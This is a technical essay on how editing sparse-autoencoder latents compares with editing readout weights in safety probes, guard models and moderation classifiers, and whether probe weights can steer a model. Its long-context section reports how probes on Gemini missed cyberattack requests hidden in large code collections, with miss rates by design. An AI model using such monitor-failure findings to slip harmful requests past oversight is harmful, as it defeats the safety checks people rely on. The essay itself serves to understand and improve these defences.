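With max pooling, the effect of an edit also depends on which token has the highest score. For example, the toy harassment head, with weights of 2 for insult and 1 for threat and a bias of −2, can score each token separately. If one token has an insult latent of 2 and another has a threat latent of 3, their scores before the bias are 4 and 3, and the probe's score is 4 − 2 = 2. Halving either the insult latent on every token or its weight changes the token scores to 2 and 3 and the final score to 1, so the two edits are equal even though a different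 token now has the highest score. Before the edit, the effective weight of the first token's insult latent was 2, which predicts a final score of 0. This prediction is too low because the threat token has the highest score once the insult latent falls below 1.5.

Editing the latent at only the highest-scoring token can give a different result from editing the weight. Suppose two tokens have insult latents of 2 and 1.5, and so scores of 4 and 3. Halving the weight lowers the scores to 2 and 1.5, for a final score of 0. Halving the latent at the first token alone changes the scores to 2 and 3, for a final score of 1. The two edits match only if the first token still has the highest score after each edit.

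With softmax pooling, raising a token's score can lower the conversation's score. With φ = 1 and token scores of 4 and 0, the weighted average is 3.93. If the second score rises to 1, the average falls to 3.86, because weight shifts from the first token to the second. This happens whenever a token's score is more than φ below the average. McKenzie and colleagues used φ = 5, which makes it rarer than with φ = 1.

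### Pooling before the readout

A probe can also pool the latents before applying the readout weights. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, built probes of this type on 1,024 selected SAE latents. The order makes no difference for the mean, but it does for the maximum, because each latent can take its highest value from a different token. In the example with an insult of 2 and a threat of 3, the pooled latents are 2 and 3, and the harassment score is 2 × 2 + 3 − 2 = 5 instead of 2.

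Multiplying a latent by a positive factor, or adding a constant to it at every token, is still equal to the same readout edit as in a linear classifier. The rule for edits that mix latents no longer holds. Suppose the team adds half of each token's threat latent to its insult latent. The insult latents of the two tokens become 2 and 1.5, the highest is still 2, and the score stays at 5. In a linear classifier, the equal edit was to raise the threat weight from 1 to 2, but here that changes the score to 2 × 2 + 2 × 3 − 2 = 8.

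Sarfati and colleagues also tested covariance pooling, which multiplies pairs of numbers computed from each token's activation and averages the products over the tokens. The same activation entry can contribute to both numbers in a pair, so doubling it can quadruple part of the score. Adding a constant to the entry at every token isn't equivalent to changing only the bias, because the constant gets multiplied by the activation's other entries.

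### Attention probes

An attention probe learns which tokens to count separately from what they contribute. It has two lists of weights, a query q and a value v:

α_t = exp(q·z_t) / Σ_u exp(q·z_u)

score = Σ_t α_t·(v·z_t) + b

The query q determines how much attention each token gets, and the value v determines what the token adds to the score. If q is zero, all tokens get equal attention, and the probe is a mean probe with v as its readout weights. *ReLope* (2026) starts training with q near zero so that the probe begins close to a mean probe and moves away from it during training.

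Each latent therefore enters the score twice. Multiplying latent i by k at every token has the same effect as multiplying both q_i and v_i by k. Changing only v_i, which looks like the readout weight, is a different edit.

The difference can reverse the direction of the effect. Suppose a text has two tokens, with latents (1, 0) and (0, 1). The query is (0, 1), the value is (3, 0.1) and the bias is zero. The first token has a high value of 3, but the second gets more attention:

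| Edit | Attention to tokens 1 and 2 | Values of tokens 1 and 2 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.27 and 0.73 | 3 and 0.1 | 0.88 |
| Double the second value weight | 0.27 and 0.73 | 3 and 0.2 | 0.95 |
| Double the second latent | 0.12 and 0.88 | 3 and 0.2 | 0.53 |
| Double the second query weight and the second value weight | 0.12 and 0.88 | 3 and 0.2 | 0.53 |
| Add 1 to the second latent at both tokens | 0.27 and 0.73 | 3.1 and 0.2 | 0.98 |

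Doubling the value weight raises the score slightly, but doubling the latent lowers it by 0.35 because attention moves away from the token that contributes most.

An engineer who looked only at v would expect the second latent to raise the score, since its value weight is positive. The effective weight of latent i at token t is

α_t·[v_i + q_i·(v·z_t − S)]

where S is the score without the bias. The first term is the latent's direct contribution, and the second comes from the shift in attention. For the second latent at token 2, this is 0.73 × [0.1 + (0.1 − 0.88)], or about −0.50. More attention to a token lowers the score whenever the token's value is below the average.

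McKenzie and colleagues show the same conflict in a real probe. In one prompt, the word "jammer" had a high value, which pointed to high stakes, but the probe gave most of its attention to "research" and "purposes" and classified the prompt as low-stakes. Raising the value weights that respond to "jammer" would do little unless the query also changed to give the word more attention.

The probes in this study read raw activations. In an attention probe, an SAE feature with decoder direction d has two effective weights: q·d for attention and v·d for content. In a linear probe it has only one, w·d. Even if v·d is zero, editing the feature can change the classification by redirecting attention. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) uses only the content part when it turns an attention probe into a steering vector.

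An additive edit is simpler when it adds the same vector δ to every token. Each attention score q·z_t then rises by q·δ, so the factor exp(q·δ) appears in both the numerator and the denominator of α_t and cancels. The attention weights stay the same, and because they sum to 1, the classifier's score rises by exactly v·δ. This is equivalent to adding v·δ to the bias, as the last row of the table shows. Adding 1 to the second latent only at token 2, where it is already active, would instead have lowered the score to 0.53.

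Clamping latent i at c for every token is also exactly equivalent to adding v_i·c to the bias and then setting q_i and v_i to zero. The clamped latent has the same value at every token, so it no longer affects the attention weights, and it adds v_i·c to the score.

An engineer can make scaling predictable by applying the edit after pooling. In the example, the attention-weighted average of the latents is (0.27, 0.73), and v contains the readout weights for this average. Doubling the average's second entry gives an output of 0.95, the same as doubling the second value weight.

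### Several heads, and an MLP in front

*Attention probes*, a post from the open-source AI research group EleutherAI, reports mixed results for single-head attention probes compared with mean probes. Probes with eight heads mostly did better than mean probes. Each head has its own query and value, so different heads can respond to different kinds of evidence.

Kramár and colleagues use this design in their work on Gemini, but they pass every activation x_t through a small MLP first:

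y_t = MLP(x_t)

score = Σ_h [ Σ_t exp(q_h·y_t)·(v_h·y_t) / Σ_t exp(q_h·y_t) ] + b

The outer sum runs over the heads h. Without the MLP, scaling a latent would be equal to scaling its query weight and its value weight in each of the H heads, or 2H weights in total. Adding δ to every token would still change only the bias, by the sum of v_h·δ over the heads.

With an MLP, as with any hidden layer, both equalities hold at the MLP's first layer, where each activation entry has 100 weights in these probes. Adding a constant to an entry at every token can now change the attention. Suppose an entry is −1 at one token and 1 at another, and the MLP applies a ReLU to it. The outputs are 0 and 1, and adding 1 to both inputs makes them 0 and 2. Only the second output has changed, so the attention can shift and the score can change by a different amount for each text. An equal edit still exists, but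 it changes the biases of the MLP's first layer instead of the bias of the final score.

| Probe | Equal to multiplying latent i by k at every token | Equal to adding δ to latent i at every token |
|---|---|---|
| Mean, max or softmax of token scores | Multiply w_i by k | Add w_i·δ to b |
| Attention, one head | Multiply q_i and v_i by k | Add v_i·δ to b |
| Attention, H heads | Multiply q_i and v_i by k in every head | Add δ times the sum of the v_i to b |
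| Attention after an MLP | Multiply column i of the MLP's first matrix by k | Change the biases of the MLP's first layer |

### Short texts and very long ones

McKenzie and colleagues trained their probes on synthetic texts to recognise high-stakes interactions, in which a model's output could have serious consequences. They used activations from Llama-3.3-70B and tested the probes on six other datasets, including medical notes and requests to AI assistants. The attention, softmax and mean probes did best, while the last-token probe did consistently poorly. Attention came first on the development data, with an average AUROC above 0.95, but softmax was slightly ahead on the test data, and neither beat the mean probe by much. With little training data, the mean probe was the strongest.

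The researchers suggest that the three best probes did well because judging the stakes often requires context from the entire conversation. Max pooling did almost as well as them on one medical dataset, where a few specific words may have been enough to judge the stakes.

Other comparisons rank the rules differently. *PoolBench* (Agarwal, 2026) tested 19 pooling rules on 17 concepts, mostly in passages of 300 to 500 tokens. The average AUROC was 0.770 for the mean, 0.764 for the last token and 0.748 for the maximum. In *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations*, the last token did best on the environmental topic, and the maximum did best on the social and governance topics. For texts of this length, the choice of rule seems to matter less than how the concept is spread over the text.

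Very long texts change this. Kramár and colleagues trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, using only prompts of under 10,000 tokens. They then hid attack requests in long collections of program code, and also tested harmless prompts that averaged more than 900,000 tokens:

| Probe | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged | Weighted error |
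|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, mean | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% | 6.18% |
| Linear, highest moving average | 11.4% | 1.7% | 13.6% | 8.63% |
| Attention | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% | 3.53% |
| MultiMax | 15.3% | 0.4% | 7.8% | 5.35% |
| Attention in rolling windows | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% | 2.64% |

The weighted error covers nine test sets and counts false alarms on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as missed attacks. The moving-average probe smooths the token scores and takes the highest smoothed score. MultiMax replaces each head's weighted average with the maximum of v_h·y_t over all tokens. The last design computes the attention-weighted average within every ten-token window and takes the maximum over the windows.

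The mean probe fails because averaging dilutes the attack. In a prompt of 900,000 tokens, an attack of 90 tokens makes up 0.01% of the average. Attention can counteract this only by giving the attack tokens much higher scores than the rest. For one token to get as much attention as 900,000 equal others combined, its score must exceed each of theirs by ln(900,000), or about 13.7. Training on short prompts doesn't require such a gap. Kramár and colleagues write that attention probes flag too much on long inputs, but at the threshold they chose, their attention probe flagged no harmless long prompts and missed most of the attacks.

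Training on long prompts also fixed the problem. An attention probe trained this way missed 1.3% of the long attacks and had a weighted error of 2.38%, but the training cost 22 times as much. The probe's advantage therefore depends on the training data as well as the pooling rule.

A team can't safely change the pooling rule of a trained probe, even if the weights stay the same. When Kramár and colleagues trained an attention probe and then scored texts with MultiMax, the probe flagged 44% of the long harmless prompts. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* reports that a direction fitted to the last token lost up to 0.10 AUROC when scored by the maximum over all tokens. Changing the pooling rule is a third kind of edit, besides latent edits and weight edits, and it calls for a new threshold and usually retraining.

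### Better detection and harder editing

Kramár and colleagues chose the rolling-window attention probe for their further experiments. They report that their findings informed the probes now running in user-facing versions of Gemini, but they don't say which design Google deployed. McKenzie and colleagues' probes were for research only.

The chosen rolling-window probe missed far fewer long attacks than the mean probe, but its response to an edit is much harder to predict. A mean probe has one readout weight per latent, and the average latents are enough to calculate the effect of changing that weight. In the rolling-window probe, an edit passes through the MLP, then changes the attention inside each window, and may change which window determines the output. An equivalent weight edit exists, but it changes 100 weights that the probe also uses for everything else.

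Kramár and colleagues used AlphaEvolve, a Google system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites programs to improve them, to try about 2,500 probe designs. The best had a weighted error of 2.53%, not significantly different from the rolling-window probe's. It is harder still to edit because it first normalises each activation. As with other normalised classifiers, no fixed weight edit can in general match the scaling of an activation entry.

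In the system that Cunningham and colleagues describe, Anthropic kept a linear probe and changed how it was trained. During training, they average the token scores over windows of 16 tokens and give more weight to errors where the probe's harm score is highest. This weighting affects only the training loss. When the probe runs, it computes a linear score at each token and smooths the scores with a moving average.

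Scaling a latent at every token therefore still equals scaling its weight. An additive edit is nearly the same as a change of bias, but the two differ at early tokens if the moving average starts from zero. In the version that Kramár and colleagues tested, each new average is half the current token's score plus half the previous average, so the edit has half its effect at the first token, three quarters at the second and almost all of it after ten.

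On a collection of earlier jailbreak attempts, this linear probe almost matched a separate classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5. The probe reads all of the model's layers, and it performed worse with fewer. These results show that a probe can detect harmful exchanges well while preserving the simple equality between editing a latent and editing a weight. They don't establish that it would beat an attention probe, because the task and text lengths differ from those in the Gemini experiments.

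Cunningham and colleagues ran the complete system in a shadow deployment on real Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic in December 2025. The probe sent about 5.5% of the traffic to the second classifier, and the full system flagged 0.05%. For exchanges that the probe sends on, the final score is 0.55 times the probe's score plus 0.45 times the second classifier's. Lowering the probe's score by 1 therefore lowers the final score by 0.55, unless the probe's score falls below the threshold for the second stage, in which case the probe doesn't send the exchange to the second classifier.

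## Moderation classifiers with several outputs

When several output heads share features, editing a latent to change one score can also change others. How hard it is to change one category alone depends on how the classifier maps the shared features to its outputs, which varies among current systems.

### From shared features to category scores

In an early OpenAI design, Markov and colleagues replaced the final output layer of a small GPT model with eight small networks, each trained to score one category. All eight networks received the same activation, but each passed it through its own 256 hidden units. Markov and colleagues found that this avoided interference between categories better than a single deep network with eight outputs, and left fewer parameters to train.

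OpenAI built its current moderation model on GPT-4o. According to *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model*, OpenAI calibrates the scores to reflect how likely a text is to belong to a category. OpenAI's June 2026 sheet for developers lists 13 categories and the model's accuracy on each, but not the layers that produce the scores.

The Singapore government's classifier is easier to examine. Tan and colleagues send each text to an OpenAI embedding model, which returns 3,072 numbers. Two layers shared by all the heads process these, and each head turns the result into probabilities with a sigmoid. For categories with two levels of severity, such as discriminatory remarks and hate speech, the head has two outputs, and the probability of the severe level must not exceed the probability of the milder one.

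*Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* (2026) uses a simpler design, with three independent linear heads on one pooled representation of a prompt and its response. One head predicts whether the request is harmful, and another predicts whether the response is harmful. The formula for a linear classifier applies directly to each head.

The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes Qwen3Guard-Stream, which checks a response token by token while another model writes it. It sends its last activation along two paths, one for judging the user's query and one for judging the response. Each path multiplies the activation by a matrix, normalises the result and passes it to two heads. The first head assigns a label of safe, controversial or unsafe, and the second assigns a category such as violence or self-harm. Both use a softmax, so each head's probabilities sum to 1, and a higher probability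 for one category leaves less for the others. The Singapore classifier can instead assign a text to several categories at once.

### A column or a cell

The readout weights of several linear heads form a matrix W, with one row per head and one column per latent. If s is the list of scores and b the list of biases, then

s = Wz + b

Multiplying latent i by k has the same effect as multiplying all of column i of the readout matrix W by k. Either edit changes the score of each head h by (k − 1) × W_hi × z_i. A weight edit can also change W_hi alone, which affects only the score of head h.

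In the toy classifier, the threat latent has a weight of 1 for harassment and 3 for violence. Suppose the moderation team decides that threats should no longer count towards harassment, because the violence category already covers them. Message B, which insults and threatens its reader, shows how the possible edits differ:

| Edit | Harassment score | Violence score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1.5 |
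| Set the threat latent to 0 | 0 | −1.5 |
| Set the threat weight to 0 in both heads | 0 | −1.5 |
| Set the threat weight to 0 in the harassment head only | 0 | 1.5 |

All three edits have the intended effect on harassment. But the latent edit also lowers the probability of violence from 0.82 to 0.18, so the classifier stops flagging a direct threat as violence. Changing the whole column of weights is equal to the latent edit. No edit that only scales latents is equal to the single-cell edit, because the threat latent would have to be 0 for one head and 1 for the other.

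In a network with hidden layers, the architecture determines whether a feature has weights that affect only one category. In the model of Markov and colleagues, each activation entry has 256 weights in every head, or 2,048 in total. Scaling the entry is equal to scaling all 2,048 weights, but an engineer who wants to change only the violence score can scale the 256 in the violence head. In the Singapore classifier, the embedding first goes through two shared layers, so the weights applied to an embedding entry affect all categories. To change only one category, an engineer has to edit the last layer, where each category's head has its own weights on the shared layers' outputs. Markov and colleagues chose separate hidden units to make the classifier more accurate, which also makes it easier to edit one category.

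Changing one category alone isn't always desirable. The "safe or unsafe" head in Tan and colleagues' classifier has its own weights and sometimes disagrees with the category heads. Across about 43,000 test texts, it flagged 4.2% as unsafe that no category head flagged, and missed 0.7% that a category head did flag. If a team lowers a weight only in the insults head, more texts will be flagged as unsafe without being assigned to any category. Editing a feature in the shared layers affects both heads, though not necessarily by the same amount. Using the highest category score as the overall score would remove the disagreement, but Tan and colleagues kept the separate head because it improves performance.

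### Changing one score through the latents

Scaling one latent can't change one score alone if other heads use that latent, but changing several latents together sometimes can. The changes d have to satisfy

W·d = t

where t lists the desired change in each score. With more latents than heads, there are usually many solutions. Any part of d at right angles to all the rows of W leaves every score unchanged, so the shortest solution has no such part. It is therefore a combination of the rows, d = Wᵀc. Substituting this into the equation gives WWᵀc = t, and so

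d = Wᵀ(WWᵀ)⁻¹t

The inverse exists as long as no row is a linear combination of the others. If one head's weights are the average of two other heads' weights, for example, no edit to the latent features can change its score without changing at least one of theirs.

To lower message B's harassment score by 1 without changing its violence score, the team sets t to (−1, 0). The shortest solution lowers the insult latent by 0.49 and raises the threat latent by 0.13 and the quotation latent by 0.14. The violence score stays at 1.5 because the increase in threat offsets the decrease in insult and the increase in quotation. This change has length 0.53, slightly longer than the 0.41 of the shortest change that ignores violence. But the edited latents represent message B as half as insulting, more threatening and partly a quotation, which isn't what the team believes about the message.

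The same solution gives a latent edit that matches the single-cell edit on every message. For each unit of threat, the team would subtract 0.49 from the insult latent and add 0.13 to the threat latent and 0.14 to the quotation latent. But if a message contains a threat and no insult, this edit makes its insult latent negative. The heads can compute a score from a negative latent, but an SAE that sets low values to zero would never produce one.

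Changing only one head's score takes a much larger edit to the latents when another head has similar weights. For example, two heads might read the same two latents with weights (1, 0.9) and (0.9, 1). To raise only the first score by 1, the first latent has to rise by 5.26 and the second has to fall by 4.74, a change of length 7.1. If the second score may move too, raising the latents by 0.55 and 0.50 is enough. This change has length 0.74, but it also raises the second score by 0.99.

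In general, the shortest change that raises one head's score by 1 and leaves the other's unchanged has the length

1 / (|w| sin θ)

where w is the first head's row and θ the angle between the two rows. Without the condition on the second head, the length would be 1/|w|. In the last example the angle is 6°, which makes the change 9.5 times as long. In the toy moderation classifier it is 50°, and the factor is 1.3. With more than two heads, θ is the angle between the head's row and the nearest combination of all the other rows, so adding a category can make the angle smaller but never larger.

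A weight edit avoids this problem. For a message whose two latents are both 1, adding 0.5 to each of the first head's weights raises that head's score by 1, however similar the second head is. Adding 1 to the first head's bias raises its score by 1 for every message.

For heads with hidden layers, such as those of Markov and colleagues, the matrix of gradients at the given input has to replace W. The solution is then accurate only for small changes. It is least reliable where two categories are hard to separate, because those cases need large changes.

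### Hate, harassment and other overlapping categories

The hate and harassment heads probably have similar weights. OpenAI's harassment category covers any target, while its hate category covers hatred based on traits such as race, religion or sexual orientation. Hateful content about an unprotected group, such as chess players, counts as harassment. Hostile wording is therefore evidence for both categories, and the main difference is the target. Editing a latent for hostility would probably move both scores, while editing a latent for the target's group would separate them better. This is an inference from the definitions, because OpenAI offers the model through an API and outsiders can't compare the weights.

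Other classifiers draw the boundary between hate and harassment differently. Tan and colleagues' labelling instructions use a list of protected traits for Singapore that doesn't include sexuality, so derogatory language about someone's sexuality counts as an insult, not as hate. A latent for such language would probably have a large weight in the hate head under OpenAI's definitions and in the insults head under the Singapore definitions. If an engineer copied a latent edit from one system to the other, it could have side effects in a different category. Qwen3Guard groups hate speech, harassment, insults and threats under "unethical acts". Its category head therefore has no separate harassment row, so an engineer can't change an insult latent's weight for harassment without also changing it for hate.

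Some of OpenAI's categories contain others. For example, "harassment/threatening" covers harassment that also includes violence or serious harm, so every text in it should also count as harassment. An edit that lowers the harassment score but leaves the "harassment/threatening" score high produces scores that contradict these definitions. Scores for nested categories ought to move together, so a latent edit that changes both may be closer to what the team wants than an edit to one readout weight.

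### Sigmoid and softmax outputs

With independent sigmoids, each probability depends only on its own head's score, so changing one cell of W changes the probability of one category. With a softmax, the probability of category i is

p_i = exp(s_i) / Σ_j exp(s_j)

and every score appears in the denominator. Changing one cell therefore changes all the probabilities.

The toy classifier can be turned into a softmax classifier by adding a third output, "neither", whose score is always 0. Message B then has these probabilities:

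| Edit | Harassment | Violence | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.33 | 0.55 | 0.12 |
| Set the threat weight to 0 in the harassment head only | 0.15 | 0.69 | 0.15 |
| Set the threat latent to 0 | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.45 |

The edit to the harassment head raises the probability of violence from 0.55 to 0.69, although the violence score is still 1.5. Violence remains about 4.5 times as likely as "neither", the other unedited category. An engineer who compares differences between scores will see that the edit changed only the harassment score, which isn't clear from the probabilities alone.

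Adding the same amount to every score in a softmax doesn't change the probabilities, because it multiplies the numerator and the denominator by the same factor. A latent therefore affects the probabilities only through the differences between the weights in its column. If its weight is 2 in every row, deleting it changes no probability, however active it is. With sigmoids, deleting the same latent would lower the probability of every category.

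When a softmax has only two outputs, it reduces to a single linear classifier. Lenin, Sangameswaran and S (2026), in *HaloGuard 2.0*, describe a guard of this kind, which reads a model's response as the model writes it and gives each token a probability of being unsafe. Its linear head has one row of 1,024 weights for "unsafe" and another for "safe". If u and v are the two scores, then

p(unsafe) = exp(u) / (exp(u) + exp(v)) = σ(u − v)

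A latent's effective weight is its "unsafe" weight minus its "safe" weight. If these are 3 and 2, the effective weight is 1. Doubling the latent has the same effect as doubling both weights, which raises the effective weight to 2. Doubling only the "unsafe" weight raises it to 4. A latent with weights of 2 for "unsafe" and 3 for "safe" lowers the probability of harm, even though its "unsafe" weight is positive.

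HaloGuard 2.0 flags a response when one token reaches a probability of 0.975 or two tokens in a row reach 0.70. In terms of u − v, these thresholds are 3.66 and 0.85. An additive edit that lowers u − v by 1 at every token has the same effect as raising both thresholds by 1, which corresponds to probabilities of 0.99 and 0.86.

When two rows are similar, a small edit that moves both categories under sigmoids has almost no effect under a softmax. With the weights (1, 0.9) and (0.9, 1), a change of length 0.74 raised the first score by 1 and the second by 0.99. A softmax over these two outputs depends only on the difference between the scores, u − v, which rises by about 0.006. Raising that difference by 1 takes a change of length 7.1.

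Qwen3Guard-Stream's two heads depend on each other. The Qwen team trained the category head only on examples labelled unsafe or controversial. If an edit to the risk head makes it label a harmless text unsafe, the system also reports a category for that text. That category may be meaningless, even though the category head is unchanged, because the category head was not trained on harmless text.

### Guards that answer in words

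Many guard models are language models that write their verdict as text. They have no separate classification head, but the final layer of a language model works like one. It has a row of weights for every token in the vocabulary, and the score of a token is the product of its row with the normalised activation. If the possible verdicts are "safe" and "unsafe", the score that decides between them is

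(w_unsafe − w_safe)·norm(h)

where h is the activation at the position where the guard writes its verdict. This is the same two-way softmax as in HaloGuard 2.0, provided that the guard gives almost no probability to any other token.

Fedorov, Plawiak and colleagues (2024) made this structure visible in *Llama Guard 3-1B-INT4*, when they compressed one of Meta's guard models to run on a phone. The model's vocabulary has about 128,000 tokens, but it uses only 20 as outputs: "safe", "unsafe", the numbers of 14 harm categories, and four for formatting. They deleted the output layer's rows for all the other tokens, which cut the layer from 262.6 million weights to about 41,000.

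Scaling an entry of h and scaling its weights give different scores because of the normalisation. But if the normalisation only divides by the activation's length and rescales each entry, the two scores have the same sign, since dividing by a positive number doesn't change the sign. The two edits therefore give the same verdict at a probability threshold of 0.5, but can give different verdicts at any other threshold.

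Llama Guard outputs categories only after it has output "unsafe". Editing the "unsafe" row can therefore determine whether any category appears, while editing the row for a category number changes only which category appears. A latent edit at every position can affect both. Some models use the same matrix to embed input tokens and score output tokens. In Llama 3.2 1B, the model that Fedorov and colleagues started from, editing the row for "unsafe" would therefore also change how the model represents that word in a message. Their compressed guard stores two separate matrices because the software for phones doesn't support sharing.

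*Shieldstral* (2026) describes a guard from the French company Mistral that takes its policy as a question, such as "Does this content promote violence?", and answers yes or no. The score is a softmax over the "yes" and "no" logits, so every category uses the same two readout rows. Changing a weight in the "yes" row therefore changes the score for every category, and a weight edit loses its usual advantage of affecting only one. A latent edit can still be limited to one category, because each question needs its own run of the model and an engineer can apply the edit in that run only.

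The model card, *Shieldstral 1.0 3B*, recommends asking about one policy at a time. A team with 13 categories would therefore run the model 13 times for each text. The team can instead list all the categories in the instructions and ask a single broad question, but then it gets only one score and can't edit the categories separately.

To teach the guard to tell similar categories apart, Mistral paired the same text with different questions during training. For example, a text that encourages someone to set fire to a house while people are asleep appears with a question about physical violence and the answer "yes", and with a question about a related category and the answer "no". On a test with newly designed categories, the guard reached an F1 score of 91.3%. It can thus separate similar categories even though they share their readout weights, so the layers that combine the question with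 the text must separate them. The easiest way to change one category is probably to reword its question, which edits neither a latent feature nor a readout weight.

The version of Qwen3Guard that answers in words offers another such option. It can label a text "controversial", and a team can count that label as unsafe (strict mode) or safe (loose mode). On the ToxicChat test, the 4-billion-parameter model of this version had an F1 score of 69.5 in strict mode and 82.8 in loose mode. On the Aegis test, it scored 90.8 in strict mode and 76.3 in loose mode. The two tests follow different policies, and a team can switch modes to fit either one without changing the model's latents or weights.

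### The "tower" feature

Flovik measured a case of spillover in experiments with SALVE. The image classifier's ten classes compete in a softmax, and SALVE uses the same factors for every class, so it edits whole columns of the readout weights.

Flovik found a feature that is often active on images of both churches and petrol pumps with tower-like shapes. Suppressing it lowered accuracy on petrol pumps, slightly raised accuracy on chain saws, and left accuracy on churches largely unchanged. Enhancing it had the opposite effect on petrol pumps and chain saws.

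Flovik attributes the difference between the first two classes to redundancy. Some old petrol pumps are shaped like columns, and the network seems to rely on the tower feature to recognise them, while churches have other features, such as stained glass and steeples. This is plausible, but accuracy is a coarse measure of spillover. An image counts as correct whenever the right class has the highest score, so the church score may have fallen considerably without affecting accuracy.

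For chain saws, Flovik suggests that the network wrongly learned to treat a tower as evidence against a chain saw. Competition between classes could also explain the result. If the network mistakes some chain saws for petrol pumps, lowering the petrol-pump score corrects those errors, even if the tower feature has no influence on the chain-saw score. Comparing the chain-saw score on the same images before and after the edit would separate the two explanations. The score should rise if Flovik is right, and stay about the same if the gain comes only from the lower petrol-pump score.

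## Whether a detector's weights can steer the model itself

A linear probe's weight vector w has the same dimension as the activation it reads, so an engineer with a good insult detector might try adding w to the model's activations. Because w detects insults, the engineer would expect adding it to cause them and subtracting it to prevent them.

Adding a·w to an activation h certainly raises the detector's score:

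w·(h + a·w) = w·h + a|w|²

Pushing a model's activations along w, the weights of a linear insult detector, raises the detector's score more than any other push of the same length. But this holds for any weights, even random ones, so it is no evidence that w has anything to do with insults. The push changes the detector's score just as a change to its bias would. Its effect on what the model writes depends on the model's later layers, which have their own weights and were not used to train the detector. Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, distinguish what a model represents from what it relies on. For example, a model that screens job applications may represent the applicant's gender without basing its decision on it. A probe could then detect gender perfectly, yet steering along its weights might not change the decision.

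### Filters and patterns

Neuroscientists had the same problem with classifiers trained on brain recordings. *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013) distinguishes a filter, the weights that extract a signal from the data, from a pattern, which describes how strongly the signal shows up in each measurement channel. In the paper's simplest example, one channel records the signal plus interference from the heartbeat, and a second records only the heartbeat. Subtracting the second from the first recovers the signal, so the filter is (1, −1). The pattern is (1, 0), because the second channel doesn't contain the signal. Someone who used the filter to locate the signal might therefore intervene in the wrong place.

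Correlated latents have the same effect on a harassment detector. Suppose an activation has just two entries, an insult latent and a slang latent, and the encoder tends to mistake slang for insults, so the two rise and fall together. Harassing messages average 1 higher than harmless ones on the insult latent, and the two groups are equal on slang. Within each group, both latents have a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.8. The within-class covariance and the mean difference are

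Σ_W = [[1, 0.8], [0.8, 1]] and Δμ = (1, 0)

If the latents are normally distributed, the best possible detector is the Fisher discriminant:

w = Σ_W⁻¹·Δμ = (1, −0.8) / 0.36 = (2.78, −2.22)

The negative weight on slang subtracts the part of the insult latent's activation that comes from slang. It doesn't mean that harassers avoid slang. The correction raises the AUROC from 0.76 for the insult latent alone to 0.88.

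As a push, the same vector is odd. Adding it to the activation makes the text more insulting but also lowers slang, which never differed between the two groups on average. How much this matters depends on how the later layers use the two latents. The table compares two pushes of length 1:

| Push | Detector's score | Behaviour, if later layers use only insult | Behaviour, if they also use slang, with twice the weight |
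|---|---|---|---|
| Along the detector's weights | +3.56 | +0.78 | −0.47 |
| Along the mean difference | +2.78 | +1 | +1 |

The detector's weights are the best choice only when the goal is to raise the detector's score, or when the model's later layers happen to use the same weights. In the last column, adding them makes the behaviour less likely, even though no detector could be more accurate on this data.

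Haufe and colleagues prove that a filter can be converted into its pattern. For a single signal, the pattern is proportional to

Σ_h·w

where Σ_h is the covariance of all the activations, with both groups together. If the groups are equally large, the example gives (1.69, 0), which has the same direction as the mean difference. Entry by entry, this is the covariance between the activation and the detector's score, so an engineer can compute it from the activations that trained the probe. Filter and pattern point the same way if the activation's entries are uncorrelated and have equal variances. With unequal variances, their signs still agree but their proportions don't. Jørgensen and Hansen cite this work to explain why they take an SAE feature's meaning from its decoder direction. The encoder is a filter, and its weights may partly serve to cancel out other features.

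A pattern can still fail to steer the model, because it describes what an activation looks like when the signal is present, not how the later layers use it. If those layers responded only to slang, pushing the activation along the mean difference would not change the behaviour.

### When reading and steering directions can be matched

Weights and pushes also behave differently under a change of units. Suppose an engineer rescales the insult latent so that all its values double. The detector's insult weight must then halve, from 2.78 to 1.39, to keep every score the same. The mean difference doubles along with the latent, so it still describes the same push. But adding the new weights to the activation raises the insult latent by 1.39 new units, or 0.69 old ones, instead of 2.78. The same detector now gives a different edit, so an instruction to "add the weights" must also specify how to convert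 weights into pushes.

Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, propose a conversion for the last layer of a language model, based on what they call the causal inner product. At that layer, the probability of the next token y after a text x is proportional to

exp(λ(x)·γ(y))

where λ(x) is the final activation and γ(y) is the token's row of output weights. *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2025) restates their definitions. The reading direction of a concept is the direction shared by the differences between rows of word pairs that differ only in that concept, such as "king" and "queen". Multiplying it by the final activation gives the log-odds of one word over the other, up to a scale factor. The steering direction has to raise these odds without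 changing the odds for any concept that can vary independently, such as whether the word is English or French.

The causal inner product is a way of multiplying reading directions that gives zero for any two such independent concepts. *When Language Representations Interact* (2026) computes it from Σ_γ, the covariance of the output rows over the whole vocabulary. The product and the steering direction that follows from it are

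⟨γ_A, γ_B⟩ = γ_A·Σ_γ⁻¹·γ_B

λ_A = Σ_γ⁻¹·γ_A

Suppose gender has the reading direction (1, 0) and language has (1, 1). Adding gender's reading direction to the activation raises the log-odds for both gender and language by 1. If the two concepts vary independently and equally across the vocabulary, Σ_γ is [[2, 1], [1, 1]] and the steering direction for gender is (1, −1). Adding this direction instead raises the log-odds for gender by 1 and leaves those for language unchanged.

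In Haufe and colleagues' account, the inverse covariance turns a pattern into a filter, while in Park and colleagues' account it turns a reading direction into a steering direction. These accounts are compatible because they start from different weights. A Fisher discriminant gets its weights from labelled texts and must account for noise in the activations. Park and colleagues take their reading directions from the model's own output layer, so these directions read the activation exactly as the model does.

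The theory covers only the last activation and concepts that come down to a choice between words. A deception probe in a middle layer falls outside it because many nonlinear layers separate the probe from the output, and deception seldom depends on one word. The evidence for the geometry is also weaker than it looks. *When Language Representations Interact* treats a product near zero as a sign that two concepts are approximately separable, but *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* reports that the orthogonality in this line of work appears practically everywhere, including where it shouldn't.

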